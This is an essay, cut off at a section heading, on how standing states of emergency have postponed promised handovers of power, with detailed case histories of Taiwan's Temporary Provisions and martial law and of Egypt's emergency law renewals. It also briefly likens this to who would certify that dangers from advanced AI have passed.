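# Permanent emergency rule and the postponement of promised handovers of power, from Taiwan, Egypt and Syria to advanced AI

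## What a state of emergency is, and how it can postpone a handover

A state of emergency is a declared legal condition in which a government may use powers it normally lacks, or suspend rights and procedures it must normally respect. Other names for it include state of siege and state of exception. Martial law is a form of it in which the military takes over policing, courts or the administration of civilians. Governments almost always justify a state of emergency by saying that the country faces a threat that ordinary rules are too slow or too weak to deal with, and that they will give up the extra powers once the danger has passed.

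A government sometimes keeps its emergency powers for decades. The Sultan of Brunei declared an emergency on 12 December 1962, a few days after an armed revolt broke out, and justified his power as temporary. He abdicated in 1967 and died in 1986, but the emergency was still in force when Despouy (1992) published that year's edition of his United Nations register of emergencies in *The Administration of Justice and the Human Rights of Detainees*.

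A standing emergency is one that a government keeps in force for years, either by renewing it or by never setting an end date. Taiwan, Egypt and Syria each spent three decades or more under one. When rulers have also promised a handover, meaning a transfer of power to elected or constitutional government, the emergency gives them a lawful-looking reason to postpone it. Advanced AI may raise the same difficulty. If a few companies or states hold the most powerful systems on everyone's behalf until the danger from AI has passed, it is unclear who could declare the danger over.

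Many emergencies end on time, and long-running ones are a minority, though not rare. Bolivia proclaimed three emergencies between 1985 and 1989, and each lasted about three months. Despouy listed 80 states that had proclaimed, extended, maintained or ended some kind of emergency regime since the start of 1985. Sheeran (2013), in *Reconceptualizing States of Emergency under International Human Rights Law*, puts the figure for 1985 to 1997 at about 95, or around half the countries in the world. According to Despouy (1997), in the tenth report of the same series, some 30 countries on the UN list had kept exceptional measures in place for long periods.

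### Declaration, renewal and derogation

The modern legal form of the state of emergency comes from the French Revolution. A decree of the Constituent Assembly distinguished a state of peace from a state of siege, in which the military commander took over the civilian authorities' job of keeping order. Most national legal systems had some version of this by the middle of the twentieth century.

A typical emergency begins when a president, monarch or cabinet declares it, naming the danger and often the area and period it covers. In many countries parliament must then approve it. When the period runs out, the emergency lapses unless the government renews it. Argentina's government proclaimed a sixty-day state of siege in October 1985 and ended it early, after about six weeks. Algeria's government declared a twelve-month emergency in February 1992 and did not lift it until 2011. Where the law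 sets no period, the emergency continues until someone with the authority to end it does so.

International law also sets conditions, mainly in Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. A state that has joined the treaty may derogate from it, meaning that it openly suspends some of its obligations for a time. It may do so only in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation" and that it has officially proclaimed. Its measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires. They may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, or breach the state's other duties under international law.

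Under *Article 4.1 and 4.2, ICCPR*, certain rights stay in force whatever happens. They are the right to life, recognition as a person before the law, freedom of thought and religion, and the bans on torture, slavery, imprisonment for debt and retroactive criminal punishment. The right to vote is missing from the list. It stands in Article 25 of the Covenant, together with the right to take part in public affairs, and a state can derogate from that article as it can from the articles on free expression, assembly and association. A government may therefore postpone an election without leaving the treaty, provided that it can show the postponement to be strictly necessary. (The American Convention on Human Rights is stricter here: it protects the right to participate in government even during an emergency.)

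The UN Human Rights Committee monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) says that a state that derogates from the Covenant, suspending some of its obligations during an emergency, must make the return to normality its "predominant objective". The measures must go no further than strictly required in duration, territory and subject matter. The state must also notify the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, when it derogates, when it extends the emergency and when it ends the derogation. Governments have often failed to do this, and the Committee said it had sometimes learned of an emergency only by chance, while reading a country's periodic report.

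None of this sets a maximum length. The UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 5*, the 1981 text that General Comment 29 replaced, allowed measures to last only as long as the life of the nation is under threat. That is an end condition, a stated event that is supposed to end the emergency. Somebody has to recognise that the event has happened, and whoever has the authority to do so is the certifier. If the certifier is the government that holds the powers, it can satisfy the time limit by finding each year that the threat continues.

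Lawyers have tried to limit such findings. In the 1980s, the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists sponsored a set of rules, the *Siracusa Principles*, because it believed governments were declaring emergencies on a pretext to repress their own people. Under these rules, a danger must be actual or imminent and must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory. It must also threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or borders, or the basic working of institutions that protect rights. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, includes this definition in its collection of election standards.

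A careful definition helps only if someone other than the government applies it. Sheeran found that the courts and committees that supervise human rights treaties seldom overturn a government's claim that an emergency exists, and prefer to ask whether particular measures were proportionate. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Britain's position that the threat of terrorism amounted to a public emergency even before any attack had taken place. Sheeran would make this practice official by letting governments decide whether there is an emergency and having judges weigh the seriousness of the danger when they review the measures. This would spare courts from endorsing doubtful claims, but the government would formally certify its own emergency, and only the proportionality test could stop a renewal.

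### The dictator who restores and the dictator who founds

In *Dictatorship* (1921), the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, distinguished two kinds of emergency rule by their purpose, calling them commissarial and sovereign dictatorship. A commissarial dictator is appointed by another authority to deal with a danger. He may set particular laws aside, but his task is to protect the existing constitution and restore it. A sovereign dictator wants to get rid of the existing order. He claims to act for a people that has yet to give itself a proper constitution, and he uses his power to create the conditions for one.

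Schmitt's model for the commissarial kind was the dictator of the Roman republic. Faced with an invasion or a revolt, the Senate would ask a consul to name a dictator for a stated task. The dictator gave up the office when he had finished, and in any case after six months. Two features of this arrangement matter for everything that follows. The dictator did not appoint himself, and the calendar could end his power even if the war was still going on. On the traditional dates the Romans used the office in this form for about three hundred years. Then, in 82 BC, Sulla took the title with no fixed term and a charge to write laws and settle the constitution, which is much closer to what Schmitt meant by sovereign dictatorship. (Sulla did resign. Julius Caesar, who became dictator for life in 44 BC, did not get the chance.)

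Schmitt's example of sovereign dictatorship was the National Convention of revolutionary France. In 1793 the Convention adopted a democratic constitution, French voters approved it, and the Convention then decreed that the government would remain "revolutionary until the peace". The constitution never took effect. The promised handover was postponed because of a real war, and the people who held power decided when that war was sufficiently over.

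One kind can turn into the other without any change in the legal text. As written, Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution was commissarial. It let the president take emergency measures, and suspend a limited set of rights, to restore public order. According to Sheeran, presidents invoked it at least 250 times in thirteen years. Soon after Hitler took power, his government used an emergency decree to suspend the constitution's articles on personal liberty. It never repealed the decree or formally abolished the constitution.

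Schmitt came to think that law could do little about this. In *Political Theology* (1922) he argued that nobody can specify in advance what an emergency will be or what it will demand, so a constitution can at most indicate who decides. Many constitutional lawyers reject this conclusion. They can accept that emergencies are unforeseeable and still argue that a constitution can fix in advance who declares one, how long it lasts, and who must consent to its renewal. The six-month term of Roman dictators supports their view, at least for the period when ambitious generals respected it.

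### Five ways of departing from a lawful emergency

By the 1970s, many governments were using the commissarial vocabulary with no evident plan to restore anything. More than two thirds of Latin American countries were under some form of emergency at the end of that decade. The United Nations asked Nicole Questiaux, a French jurist, to study the problem. Her *Study of the implications for human rights of recent developments* (1982) sorted the departures from lawful emergency into five types. Despouy, who took over the subject from her, later rearranged the scheme and supplied many of the cases.

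Failing to give the other parties to the treaty proper notice of an emergency is the mildest departure, since the declaration may still be valid at home. Uruguay's military government sent a notice saying little more than that everyone recognised the country's situation as exceptional. The Human Rights Committee held that this was not enough to justify a derogation, and found numerous violations of the Covenant.

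In a de facto emergency, a government uses exceptional powers without declaring an emergency, or keeps using them after officially lifting one. Despouy confirmed de facto emergencies in at least 20 countries between 1985 and 1997. Togo's government told him in 1987 that it had needed only a few days of curfew, but he concluded that the restrictions under the curfew amounted to an emergency.

A permanent emergency is one that the government keeps renewing, or leaves in place, until it becomes the normal way of governing. Paraguay lived under one without interruption from 1954 to 1987, and Colombia had emergencies of various kinds almost continuously for about forty years. Colombia held competitive elections for most of that time, so permanent emergencies are not limited to dictatorships.

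A complex emergency arises when exceptional decrees accumulate alongside the ordinary law. Military governments in Latin America issued "institutional acts" that ranked above the constitution, then passed laws under them that looked ordinary and applied whether or not an emergency was in force. The old constitution still applied wherever no decree had overridden it. Despouy thought the complexity was meant to let officials use either the normal rules or the special ones, as the moment required.

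Questiaux's last type, the institutionalised emergency, bears most directly on handovers. It concerns regimes that present emergency rule as "restricted" or "gradual" democracy. The ruler describes the present arrangements as a stage on the way to a new constitution, and no longer says that the old one will return. Calling the democracy "gradual" lets him postpone the handover through steps whose timing he controls. If it is also "restricted", he can reduce what he eventually hands over, and so keep his promise to the letter while giving up rather little.

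The usual instrument is a new constitution, put to a referendum while censorship and limits on political activity are in force. Despouy found that such constitutions declare lawful whatever the regime did under its institutional acts, absorb those acts into the permanent text or into "temporary" provisions meant to last a good while, and give the practice of emergency rule constitutional rank. He describes the emergency as now "disguised as the rule of law". In Schmitt's terms, the regime is a sovereign dictatorship using the language of a commissarial one. Kornioti and Nowrot record that the International Law Association's separate list of five types, drawn up at its Warsaw conference in 1988, also ended with an "institutionalized" emergency, though the Association classed it as de facto.

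Despouy calls institutionalisation perhaps the most dangerous of the anomalies, but his own examples give some reason to doubt it. He names the Philippines under Marcos, Chile under Pinochet and Uruguay. Uruguay's voters rejected the generals' draft constitution in 1980. Chile's constitution of the same year kept Pinochet in office but required a plebiscite at the end of his term. He lost it in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990. A written timetable gives a ruler's opponents a date to organise around, which they lack under a permanent emergency with no timetable.

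### Direct and indirect postponement

An emergency can delay a handover directly, when the law suspends elections or extends terms of office, as it did in Taiwan. The postponement is then visible, because a scheduled vote does not happen and anyone can look up the decree that stopped it.

A state of emergency can also delay a handover indirectly, by suppressing the people who could win power or demand it. The government holds elections on schedule, as Egypt and Syria did, but uses its emergency powers to detain candidates, ban parties, close newspapers and break up meetings. Despouy describes how Cold War governments recast their critics as agents of a foreign enemy, which turned ordinary opposition into a security matter. He also cites cases, taken up by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, of members of parliament who spent more than twenty years in detention without charge or trial. They were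 held under security laws of a kind common in Commonwealth countries, which did not always require a declared emergency.

That last detail makes it harder to show what emergency law causes. If governments can lock up their rivals under ordinary statutes, or under a curfew that they decline to call an emergency, then a regime with an emergency law might have done much the same without one. Direct postponement is easier to attribute to the law, because a constitution that fixes an election date usually has to be suspended or amended before the date can move. For indirect postponement, the evidence has to show which power the police or the courts used against whom, and whether ordinary law would have given them the same power. Even then, it may be impossible to know whether the opposition would have won.

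### Five questions to put to every case

Cases as different as Taiwan and Syria are comparable only if the same questions are put to each of them. Five will do.

1. Who promised what, and for when? A ruler who never promised a handover cannot postpone one. A promise with a date is also much easier to hold someone to than a promise to restore democracy "when conditions allow".

2. What threat did the rulers name? It may have been perfectly real. Brunei had an armed revolt in 1962. A real threat at the start is no evidence, however, that the threat was still there twenty years on, and the danger has to be current or imminent at each renewal for the emergency to remain lawful.

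3. Who certified the threat? The certifier might be the ruler, a parliament that the ruler controls, a court or a foreign body. It matters what the certifier stood to lose by finding that the danger had passed.

4. How did the emergency postpone the handover? The postponement may have been direct, indirect or both, and a government may switch from one to the other when cancelling elections becomes embarrassing.

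5. How did the emergency end, and what survived it? The formal end can mislead. France declared an emergency in November 2015, after attacks in Paris that killed 130 people, and let it expire two years later. By then, according to the Transnational Institute's *When a Temporary State of Emergency becomes Permanent*, many of the emergency powers had passed into ordinary law. This is carry-over, the re-enactment of emergency powers as everyday legislation. Where it happens, the date on which an emergency ended says little about when the government lost the powers that came with it.

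## Taiwan, 1948 to 1991: a constitution in force and suspended at once

The Republic of China took over Taiwan in 1945, after fifty years of Japanese rule. Its governing party was the Kuomintang (KMT), the Chinese Nationalist Party led by Chiang Kai-shek. In 1949 the KMT lost the civil war to the Communists and withdrew to the island, taking with it a democratic constitution written for all of China. The National Assembly had adopted *The Constitution of the Republic of China* (1947) a year before it took effect on 25 December 1947.

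The constitution in effect promised elected government with fixed terms. Members of the Legislative Yuan, the lawmaking body, had three-year terms. Delegates to the National Assembly, which chose the president, and members of the Control Yuan, an oversight body, had six-year terms. A president could be re-elected once. Article 9 barred military courts from trying anyone who was not on active military service. The constitution remained in force throughout, yet Chiang was president, with one short break, until he died in 1975, and legislators from the first election still held their seats in 1990.

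The government relied on two emergency instruments, which had different legal forms and functions and ended almost four years apart. Some accounts treat them as one and date its end to 1987.

| | Temporary Provisions | Martial law on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 10 May 1948 to 1 May 1991 | 20 May 1949 to 15 July 1987 |
| Legal form | An addition to the constitution | A military order |
| Main effect | Freed the president from checks on emergency measures and, from 1960, from the term limit | Put courts and administration under military command and sent civilians before military judges |
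| Who could end it | The president; until 1960 the legislature could ask him to | The president; the legislature could ask him to |

Neither of them, as first written, postponed an election to the legislature. That took a court ruling.

### The Temporary Provisions of 1948

In July 1947 the government ordered a general mobilisation against the Communists. The constitution came into force five months later, and Chiang's advisers worried that it left the president too weak to fight the war. Article 39 required the legislature to approve or confirm any declaration of martial law. Article 43 allowed emergency orders only for natural disasters, epidemics and economic crises, and only while the legislature was in recess, and the legislature had to ratify them within a month.

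Wang (2025), in *1948年《動員戡亂時期臨時條款》的醞釀與制定*, compared Chiang's diary with those of his aides and with party archives, and found that Chiang had been preparing a measure like the Temporary Provisions since the end of 1947. Historians used to think that the KMT had improvised the Provisions in April 1948 to persuade him to run for president, after he had offered to stand aside for the scholar Hu Shih. A draft from late March let the president issue orders and take "expedient" measures in anything connected with the war. Chiang changed this so that he could issue orders without following legal procedure. His drafter restored the vaguer wording, and an aide assured Chiang that "expedient" already implied this power. The draft was to lapse when the "period of suppression" ended, but it did not specify who would decide when it had ended.

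The text that the National Assembly passed on 18 April was milder. The president could take emergency measures without being bound by Articles 39 and 43, but only with a resolution of his cabinet, the Executive Yuan. The legislature could alter or revoke the measures, and could ask the president to declare the emergency period over. Delegates who wanted more power for the Assembly also won a review date. The president had to convene an extraordinary session by 25 December 1950, and if the emergency period had not ended by then, the session was to decide whether to extend or repeal the Provisions. The Provisions would not lapse if the session did not take place, so this was weaker than a sunset clause. According to the Taipei Times, the minister who had rewritten the draft defended it as temporary, saying that "once the rebellion is suppressed, it will expire."

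Within weeks, a legal scholar warned that Weimar Germany had tried a similar arrangement and that the checks would probably count for little in Chinese politics as it then was. He was right about the checks, though the government used the emergency power itself fairly rarely. Wang lists eleven occasions between 1948 and 1988, seven of them before the government moved to Taiwan. Chiang used the power on the island once, to pay for rebuilding after floods in 1959. Wang agrees with those constitutional historians who see no logical link between the 1948 text and the authoritarian system of the 1950s. They blame the amendments of the 1960s for the damage. The review date had passed long before those amendments, and according to the Taipei Times, the Provisions were extended indefinitely in 1954.

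### Martial law and the military courts

Peace talks between the KMT and the Communists failed on 20 April 1949, and three days later the Communists took Nanjing, the capital. Chen Cheng, the governor of Taiwan, declared martial law on the island on 19 May, effective the next day. He feared that Communist agents would slip in among the retreating Nationalists, and he had recently faced student protests against police brutality. According to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan in Time*, his order closed all but three ports, imposed curfews, and banned strikes, public gatherings, price rises and the spreading of rumours.

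Chen's authority to do this is disputed. Under Article 39, only the president could declare martial law, and the legislature had to approve. Chen claimed in his memoir that he had acted on direct orders from the central government. The president had declared martial law across most of China in December 1948, but *Martial Law Declared in Taiwan Province* (Qiu, 2007) confirms that this decree excluded Taiwan. *Political Offences in Taiwan* (1971), an article in *The China Quarterly* by a former political prisoner, points out that the Temporary Provisions had released the president from Article 39. But the release applied to a president acting with his cabinet, and Wang's list of measures taken under it includes none for Taiwan in May 1949. Chen's order therefore seems to need another legal basis.

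Following a valid procedure probably would not have changed much, since a government that wanted martial law on the island in the summer of 1949 could have declared it properly within days. The declaration's validity matters more for the people whom military judges convicted, because without valid martial law, Article 9 should have kept them out of military courts.

The martial law statute put local officials and judges under the orders of the supreme commander. It also listed ten kinds of offence, not only treason, that the military could try itself or pass to the ordinary courts. *Martial Law*, a human rights text on the period, lists homicide, robbery, forgery and damage to property among these offences. It also counts more than thirty regulations that the authorities issued under the statute, including bans on new parties and newspapers.

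Most political defendants were tried under a separate law, the Statute for Punishment of Rebellion of June 1949, which also sent civilians to military courts. In 1956 the Grand Justices, the panel that interprets the constitution, broadened the statute further by ruling in Interpretation No. 68 that anyone who had once belonged to a rebellious organisation still belonged to it until he gave himself up. A person could therefore stand trial in the 1960s for having joined a group on the mainland in the 1940s. *Political Offences in Taiwan* argues that the ruling covered practically every political case, because the courts treated dissent as a sign of membership in some conspiracy.

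The best official count comes from the Transitional Justice Commission, which the government set up in 2018 to open political archives and investigate past abuses. The Commission worked with archivists and university researchers to build a public database of political cases, which held 13,268 cases by February 2021, a year after its launch (Taipei Times, 2021). A Taipei Times (2021) article from that October gives 21,257 "victims of state violence". This figure counts victims rather than cases, so it is not simply an update of the earlier one. When the database opened, it covered only cases that had gone to trial, as the Commission's acting head told Taiwan Today, so it leaves out people whom the security forces killed or detained without trial. The totals also do not separate defendants who did work for the Communist underground from people convicted for an opinion. *生死之間* (Hsieh, 2012),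 a master's thesis based on court judgments, reports at least 800 deaths under martial law. The figures may still change, because the government's progress report of August 2026, *轉型正義業務 114 年推動成果* (2026), lists collecting political archives among its tasks.

The records also show how closely Chiang followed the trials. He took part in proceedings 4,101 times, more than any other senior official. He had intervened in 80 per cent of the cases where the military threw out a first verdict and imposed a harsher one, according to the International Center for Transitional Justice's *State Repression Framework Outlined* (2021). The political scientist Su (2021), in *臺灣白色恐怖時期政治案件終審結果之解析*, found that defendants whose cases Chiang reviewed were more likely to be sentenced to death. Grave cases were presumably more likely to reach him, and Su used a type of two-stage model meant to correct for such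 selection. Su also found that both death sentences and acquittals increased in the six months after the Korean War broke out in June 1950, so the courts responded to danger, but not only by becoming harsher.

### How the first legislature came to stay

The first legislators' terms ran out on 7 May 1951. Chiang consulted the Legislative Yuan, whose members' own seats were at stake, and they stayed for another year. He repeated the process in 1952 and 1953. By January 1954 the third extension had four months left, and the six-year terms of the Control Yuan were also about to expire. The cabinet asked the Grand Justices whether both bodies could carry on.

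The justices answered before the end of the month. In the Judicial Yuan's *J. Y. Interpretation No.31* (1954), they reasoned that a "severe calamity" had made new elections "de facto impossible". They held that the constitution required five working branches of government, and that letting two of them stop would defeat that purpose. All first-term members of those two branches would therefore stay in office until their successors were lawfully elected and had convened.

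Until that ruling, someone had to renew the legislators' terms every year, but afterwards the terms continued automatically. The justices set no end date and named nobody to certify that the condition for ending the extension had been met, so the matter fell to the government, which organised elections. The condition was also harder to meet than it looks, because the constitution distributed seats across all of China and elections "in accordance with the laws" therefore had to include provinces that the Communists held. Interpretation No. 31 does not mention the mainland, but a later amendment to the National Assembly's *Temporary Provisions Effective During the Period of the Communist Rebellion* (1948) provided that elections would take place there "one by one, as each area is recovered."

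The National Assembly needed no ruling to stay in office. Under Article 28 of the constitution, its delegates served until the next Assembly convened, and none was in prospect. Chiang needed their votes because they elected the president. In March 1954, the official gazette published an amendment to the presidential election law (總統府公報, *修正總統副總統選舉罷免法第四條條文*, 1954). A sole candidate who failed to win a majority of all delegates could now win a second ballot with a majority of those present, which made winning easier if many delegates were absent.

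That left the limit of two terms, which Chiang reached in 1960. The Assembly lifted it for as long as the emergency period lasted. The amended text, 總統府公報's *動員戡亂時期臨時條款* (1960), also removes the legislature's right to ask for an end to the emergency period, a change at least as important. Chiang, whom the emergency allowed to stay in office, was now the only person who could declare it over. Only the Assembly could repeal the Provisions, and its delegates also kept their seats for as long as the government held no new election, so neither Chiang nor the Assembly had much reason to challenge the other.

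The delegates benefited from this arrangement. In 1948 some of them had demanded the power to initiate national laws and put them to a referendum. They received it in February 1966, through an amendment to the *動員戡亂時期臨時條款* (總統府公報, 1966). Other amendments let the president create a body to set policy for the mobilisation and reorganise the central government as he saw fit.

The government began holding some national elections on Taiwan in 1969, and a 1972 amendment put them on a regular cycle. Voters could fill vacancies and choose additional members, who had the same powers as the old ones, but voters could not remove anyone elected on the mainland. The president could also suspend these elections by emergency decree. President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, did so during the campaign of December 1978, when the United States announced that it would recognise Beijing. The vote took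 place two years later.

The government could not hold an election across all of China, but it could have held one on Taiwan, where local elections took place regularly throughout the period. The KMT's objection was political. It claimed to be the lawful government of all China, and until 1971 it held China's seat at the United Nations on that basis. A legislature chosen by Taiwan alone would have undermined the claim. This was a serious concern for the government, but it did not make an election on Taiwan impossible, and it was not evidence of military danger.

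### How real the threat was

The danger in 1949 was real and severe. Within a year the KMT went from claiming a country of some 450 million people to holding a few islands with about 11 million, and the Communists intended to take those as well. The 1950s were only somewhat safer. The United States sent its navy into the Taiwan Strait when the Korean War began and signed a defence treaty with the KMT government in 1954, which made an invasion of the main island much harder. But Communist forces shelled the KMT's outposts off the Chinese coast in 1954 and again, heavily, in 1958, and took some of the smaller islands in 1955.

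The Provisions applied to a period of "Communist rebellion", so by their own terms the emergency would end only when the government defeated the rebellion. *Political Offences in Taiwan* describes the government's declared intention as keeping the emergency until it had reconquered the whole of China, "that is, indefinitely". Yet the Taipei Times reports that Chiang's last serious plan to invade came to nothing in 1965, and that the KMT had essentially given up the idea by the end of the decade. The government still had to defend Taiwan against attack, but the legal condition for ending the emergency was victory in a war it no longer expected to fight.

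Taiwan Review's *Emergency Decree Lifted* (1987) reprints the statement the government made on 14 July, when it lifted martial law. The government's spokesman said that the authorities had had "no other choice" in 1949, had since applied emergency measures only to a very limited degree, and had meanwhile built up democracy, prosperity and social stability. The spokesman also said that the measures had affected citizens so little that some did not know there was an emergency. If the measures hardly touched anyone, it is difficult to see why the island's safety required them for thirty-eight years. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the fact that thousands of people had gone before military judges.

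Official views of the danger in the 1980s also conflict. In July 1987 the government's spokesman insisted that the Communist threat "has not diminished". In *History of Constitutional Revisions in the Republic of China*, its information office later attributed the repeal of the Temporary Provisions to "reduced tension in the Taiwan Strait" at the end of the decade. Both views have some support. Beijing had stopped its routine shelling of the offshore islands in 1979 and was proposing talks, but it had not given up its claim to Taiwan or its readiness to use force.

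### From the end of martial law to an elected president

Opposition politicians founded the Democratic Progressive Party in September 1986 in open defiance of the ban on new parties, and the government let them. Chiang Ching-kuo lifted martial law effective 15 July 1987. Military courts stopped trying civilians. The government offered reduced sentences and the return of civil rights, but not new trials, to civilians still in prison after military trials.

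A National Security Act took over some of what martial law had covered, including entry to and exit from the country, security searches, and restrictions on coasts and mountains, while censorship passed from the military to the information office. Critics called the Act a repackaging of martial law. The spokesman called that "completely false", and his objection was fair with regard to military trials. But the emergency period and prosecutions for sedition continued. The magazine publisher Deng Nan-jung, who had called the Temporary Provisions the source of all chaos in Taiwanese politics, was facing a sedition charge in April 1989. He burned himself to death that month as police came to arrest him.

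In March 1990 thousands of students gathered at the Chiang Kai-shek Memorial Hall in Taipei. Abolishing the Provisions was one of their main demands. President Lee Teng-hui, who had succeeded Chiang Ching-kuo in 1988, met their leaders and promised a national conference on reform. In April the Legislative Yuan, where constitutional doubts had arisen during a budget review, asked the Grand Justices whether its oldest members could stay in office indefinitely.

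The justices answered on 21 June in the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 261* (1990). They called periodic elections indispensable to constitutional democracy and held that none of the texts on which the old members relied (Interpretation No. 31, Article 28 and the 1972 amendment) had ever been meant to allow indefinite terms. Members who had never faced re-election had to leave by 31 December 1991, or at once if they could not do their work or often failed to do it. The government had to organise a nationwide election with some at-large seats.

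The justices set a calendar date to replace an end condition that had depended on an event. They did not find that the calamity of 1954 had passed, and they accepted that the constitution's rules for electing these bodies were "still not entirely applicable" because the mainland remained out of reach. Their reading of No. 31 is open to question, since No. 31 contains no limit and the Judicial Yuan had left it alone for thirty-six years. The size of the court's contribution is also debatable, given the crowds that spring and a president who wanted reform. At the least, the court set a deadline that the old members could not vote down.

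The deadline probably made the next step easier. On 22 April 1991 the first National Assembly abolished the Temporary Provisions. Its delegates were due to lose their seats that December whatever they did, so a refusal would have gained them little. Eight days later Lee announced that the period of Communist rebellion would end on 1 May. He did not claim that anyone had suppressed the rebellion. He said that Taiwan would no longer seek to unify China by force, and that it would now regard the Communist Party as a political entity controlling the mainland. Opponents of repeal had argued that the war was still going on and that the law should reflect this. Lee, as sole certifier, ended the emergency by reclassifying the enemy. (On the front-line islands of Kinmen and Matsu martial law lasted longer still, until 7 November 1992, as Taiwan Today records.)

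Taiwan's voters elected a new National Assembly in December 1991 and, a year later, their first full Legislative Yuan. Constitutional amendments of 1992 and 1994 restored the two-term limit and provided for a direct presidential election, which took place in March 1996. The handover came roughly forty-five years after the first legislators' terms should have ended.

The new amendments kept one power from the Temporary Provisions in altered form. A president may still issue emergency orders with the cabinet's agreement. But under the current text of the amendments, 司法院's *中華民國憲法增修條文* (1991), the order must go to the legislature within ten days and lapses at once if the legislature refuses its consent. Under the Temporary Provisions, a measure stood unless the legislature acted against it. The president also may not dissolve the legislature while an emergency order or martial law is in effect.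 The Grand Justices narrowed the exception for postponed elections as well. The Judicial Yuan's Interpretation No. 499 (2000) held that an election must take place when the fixed term ends unless there is just cause to delay it, of the kind that No. 31 had described.

The threat from China outlasted all of this. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's main ports in the weeks before the 1996 presidential vote, but the election went ahead on schedule. If the law had required the danger to pass before the handover, the handover would still not have happened. Premier Yu Kuo-hwa had suggested a better test in 1987, when he said that lifting martial law meant only that Taiwan could now manage a crisis "in a democratic manner". By that test, an emergency should end once ordinary institutions can deal with the threat, however serious it remains. This is close to the International Covenant's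 test of strict necessity.

This makes the later years of the emergency hard to justify on security grounds. The elected governments of the 1990s faced the same enemy without military trials or an unelected legislature, so anyone who thinks Taiwan still needed them in 1975 has to explain what they added to its defence. It doesn't prove that the emergency was needless in 1949, or that the government could safely have lifted it in 1955, because by 1987 Taiwan was much richer and better defended, and its institutions had had decades to settle.

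## Egypt, 1981 to 2012: an emergency renewed by vote for thirty-one years

Taiwan's Temporary Provisions had no expiry date after 1954, and from 1960 only the president could declare the emergency over. Egypt's 1971 constitution avoided both problems on paper. Under Article 148, the president could declare a state of emergency but had to submit the declaration to the People's Assembly, the elected parliament, within fifteen days. The declaration had to set a fixed period, which only the Assembly could extend. Egypt's government described these rules in the United Nations' *Core document forming part of the reports of the States Parties* (1993), when the Assembly had already been extending the same emergency for about ten years.

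The state of emergency began on 6 October 1981, when Islamist militants in the army shot President Anwar Sadat at a military parade. His vice-president, Hosni Mubarak, took over the following week and governed under the emergency throughout his presidency. The emergency expired on 31 May 2012, more than fifteen months after an uprising forced him out.

### Law 162 of 1958

The emergency powers came from a law that President Gamal Abdel Nasser issued when Egypt and Syria were briefly one country. The United Arab Republic's *Decree 162 on the State of Emergency* (1958), usually known as Law 162, allowed the president to declare an emergency over war or the threat of war, internal disturbances, disasters or epidemics. He could then, by written or spoken order, restrict people's freedom to meet, move and live where they chose, and arrest anyone he considered suspect or dangerous to public order.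 Searches no longer had to follow the code of criminal procedure. He could also open letters, censor and close newspapers, seize property and clear whole districts. In practice, the Interior Ministry exercised these powers (Human Rights Watch, 2008).

The president also controlled the state security courts set up under the emergency law. He appointed their judges, could seat army officers among them, and could send the courts ordinary crimes as well as breaches of his own orders. Defendants could not appeal. A verdict became final only when the president ratified it. After an acquittal, he could order a retrial before other judges, but he had to accept a second acquittal. Under an early version of the law, detainees had to wait six months before they could complain to one of these courts, and a release order took effect only if the president approved it.

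The emergency law originally required a declaration to state its reason, area and starting date, but not when the emergency would end. According to Questiaux's 1982 study for the United Nations, a 1972 amendment added that requirement. Writing in the first year of Mubarak's emergency, Questiaux praised the law for its attention to the temporary character of emergencies (paragraph 94). This was a fair reading of the text, but the requirement to state a period did not limit how many times the emergency could be renewed.

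### Seventeen months without an emergency

Egypt had ended emergencies before. According to *Emergency law in Egypt*, an encyclopedia article, Nasser declared one during the Suez crisis of 1956 and lifted it in 1964. He declared another, the first under Law 162, when war broke out with Israel in June 1967. It continued after his death, and Sadat ended it on 15 May 1980, a year after signing a peace treaty with Israel. That emergency lasted thirteen years, but it ended for roughly the reason the law assumed, which was that the war was over.

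Both sides of the later argument could cite the seventeen months that followed. With no emergency in force, militants killed President Sadat, and two days later others attacked the police in the city of Asyut and killed dozens of officers, so a government could reasonably fear a revolt. But Sadat had been able to carry out mass arrests without Law 162. In September 1981 he had ordered the arrest of more than 1,500 critics of many political persuasions under an article of the constitution that let the president act against dangers to national unity, and the arrests did not prevent his assassination.

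### The renewals

Sadat's interim successor declared the new emergency for one year, by Decree 560. The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) describes the decree as a temporary measure that the authorities then repeatedly extended. According to Legal Agenda, a legal research organisation, the old constitution did not limit how many times the Assembly could prolong an emergency.

Parliament usually renewed the emergency quickly. In February 2003 the government introduced its bill without notice, three months before the current term ran out, and members passed it the same day, Human Rights Watch (2003) reported. The 2008 renewal took a matter of hours, according to the news agency IPS. In 2006 members from the Muslim Brotherhood, a banned Islamist movement whose candidates ran as independents, protested by wearing black sashes with the slogan "No to the Emergency Law", according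 to Daily News Egypt's *Opposition voices anger over renewal of Emergency Laws*. The 2008 renewal passed by 305 votes to 103, as The Media Line's *Egypt Extends Emergency Law by Two Years* records. The 2010 renewal passed by 308 to 101, according to Human Rights Watch (2010), although Watani International's *The emergency law has been extended for two more years* (2010) gives 103 votes against.

The opposition could not have won any of these votes, because Mubarak's National Democratic Party held more than two thirds of the seats. An opposition politician quoted in *EGYPT* (Morrow, 2006) said the 2006 renewal "didn't take anyone by surprise".

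| Date | Term | Reason that the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 1981 | One year, by decree | The assassination of Sadat |
| 1982 to 2000 | Repeated extensions, usually for three years at a time, according to *Emergency law in Egypt* | Internal security, and in the 1990s an Islamist insurgency |
| 23 February 2003 | Three years | The international situation and terrorism |
| 30 April 2006 | Two years | The need for security until parliament adopted an anti-terrorism law, as Daily News Egypt reported |
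| 26 May 2008 | Two years, or until an anti-terrorism law if that came sooner | Ordinary laws could not resist terrorism, and the new law was not ready |
| 11 May 2010 | Two years | Terrorism and drug trafficking, again until a new law was ready |

Through 2003, the government justified the emergency by citing a danger. From 2006, it also cited the lack of legislation that it had itself promised to introduce.

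### The promised anti-terrorism law

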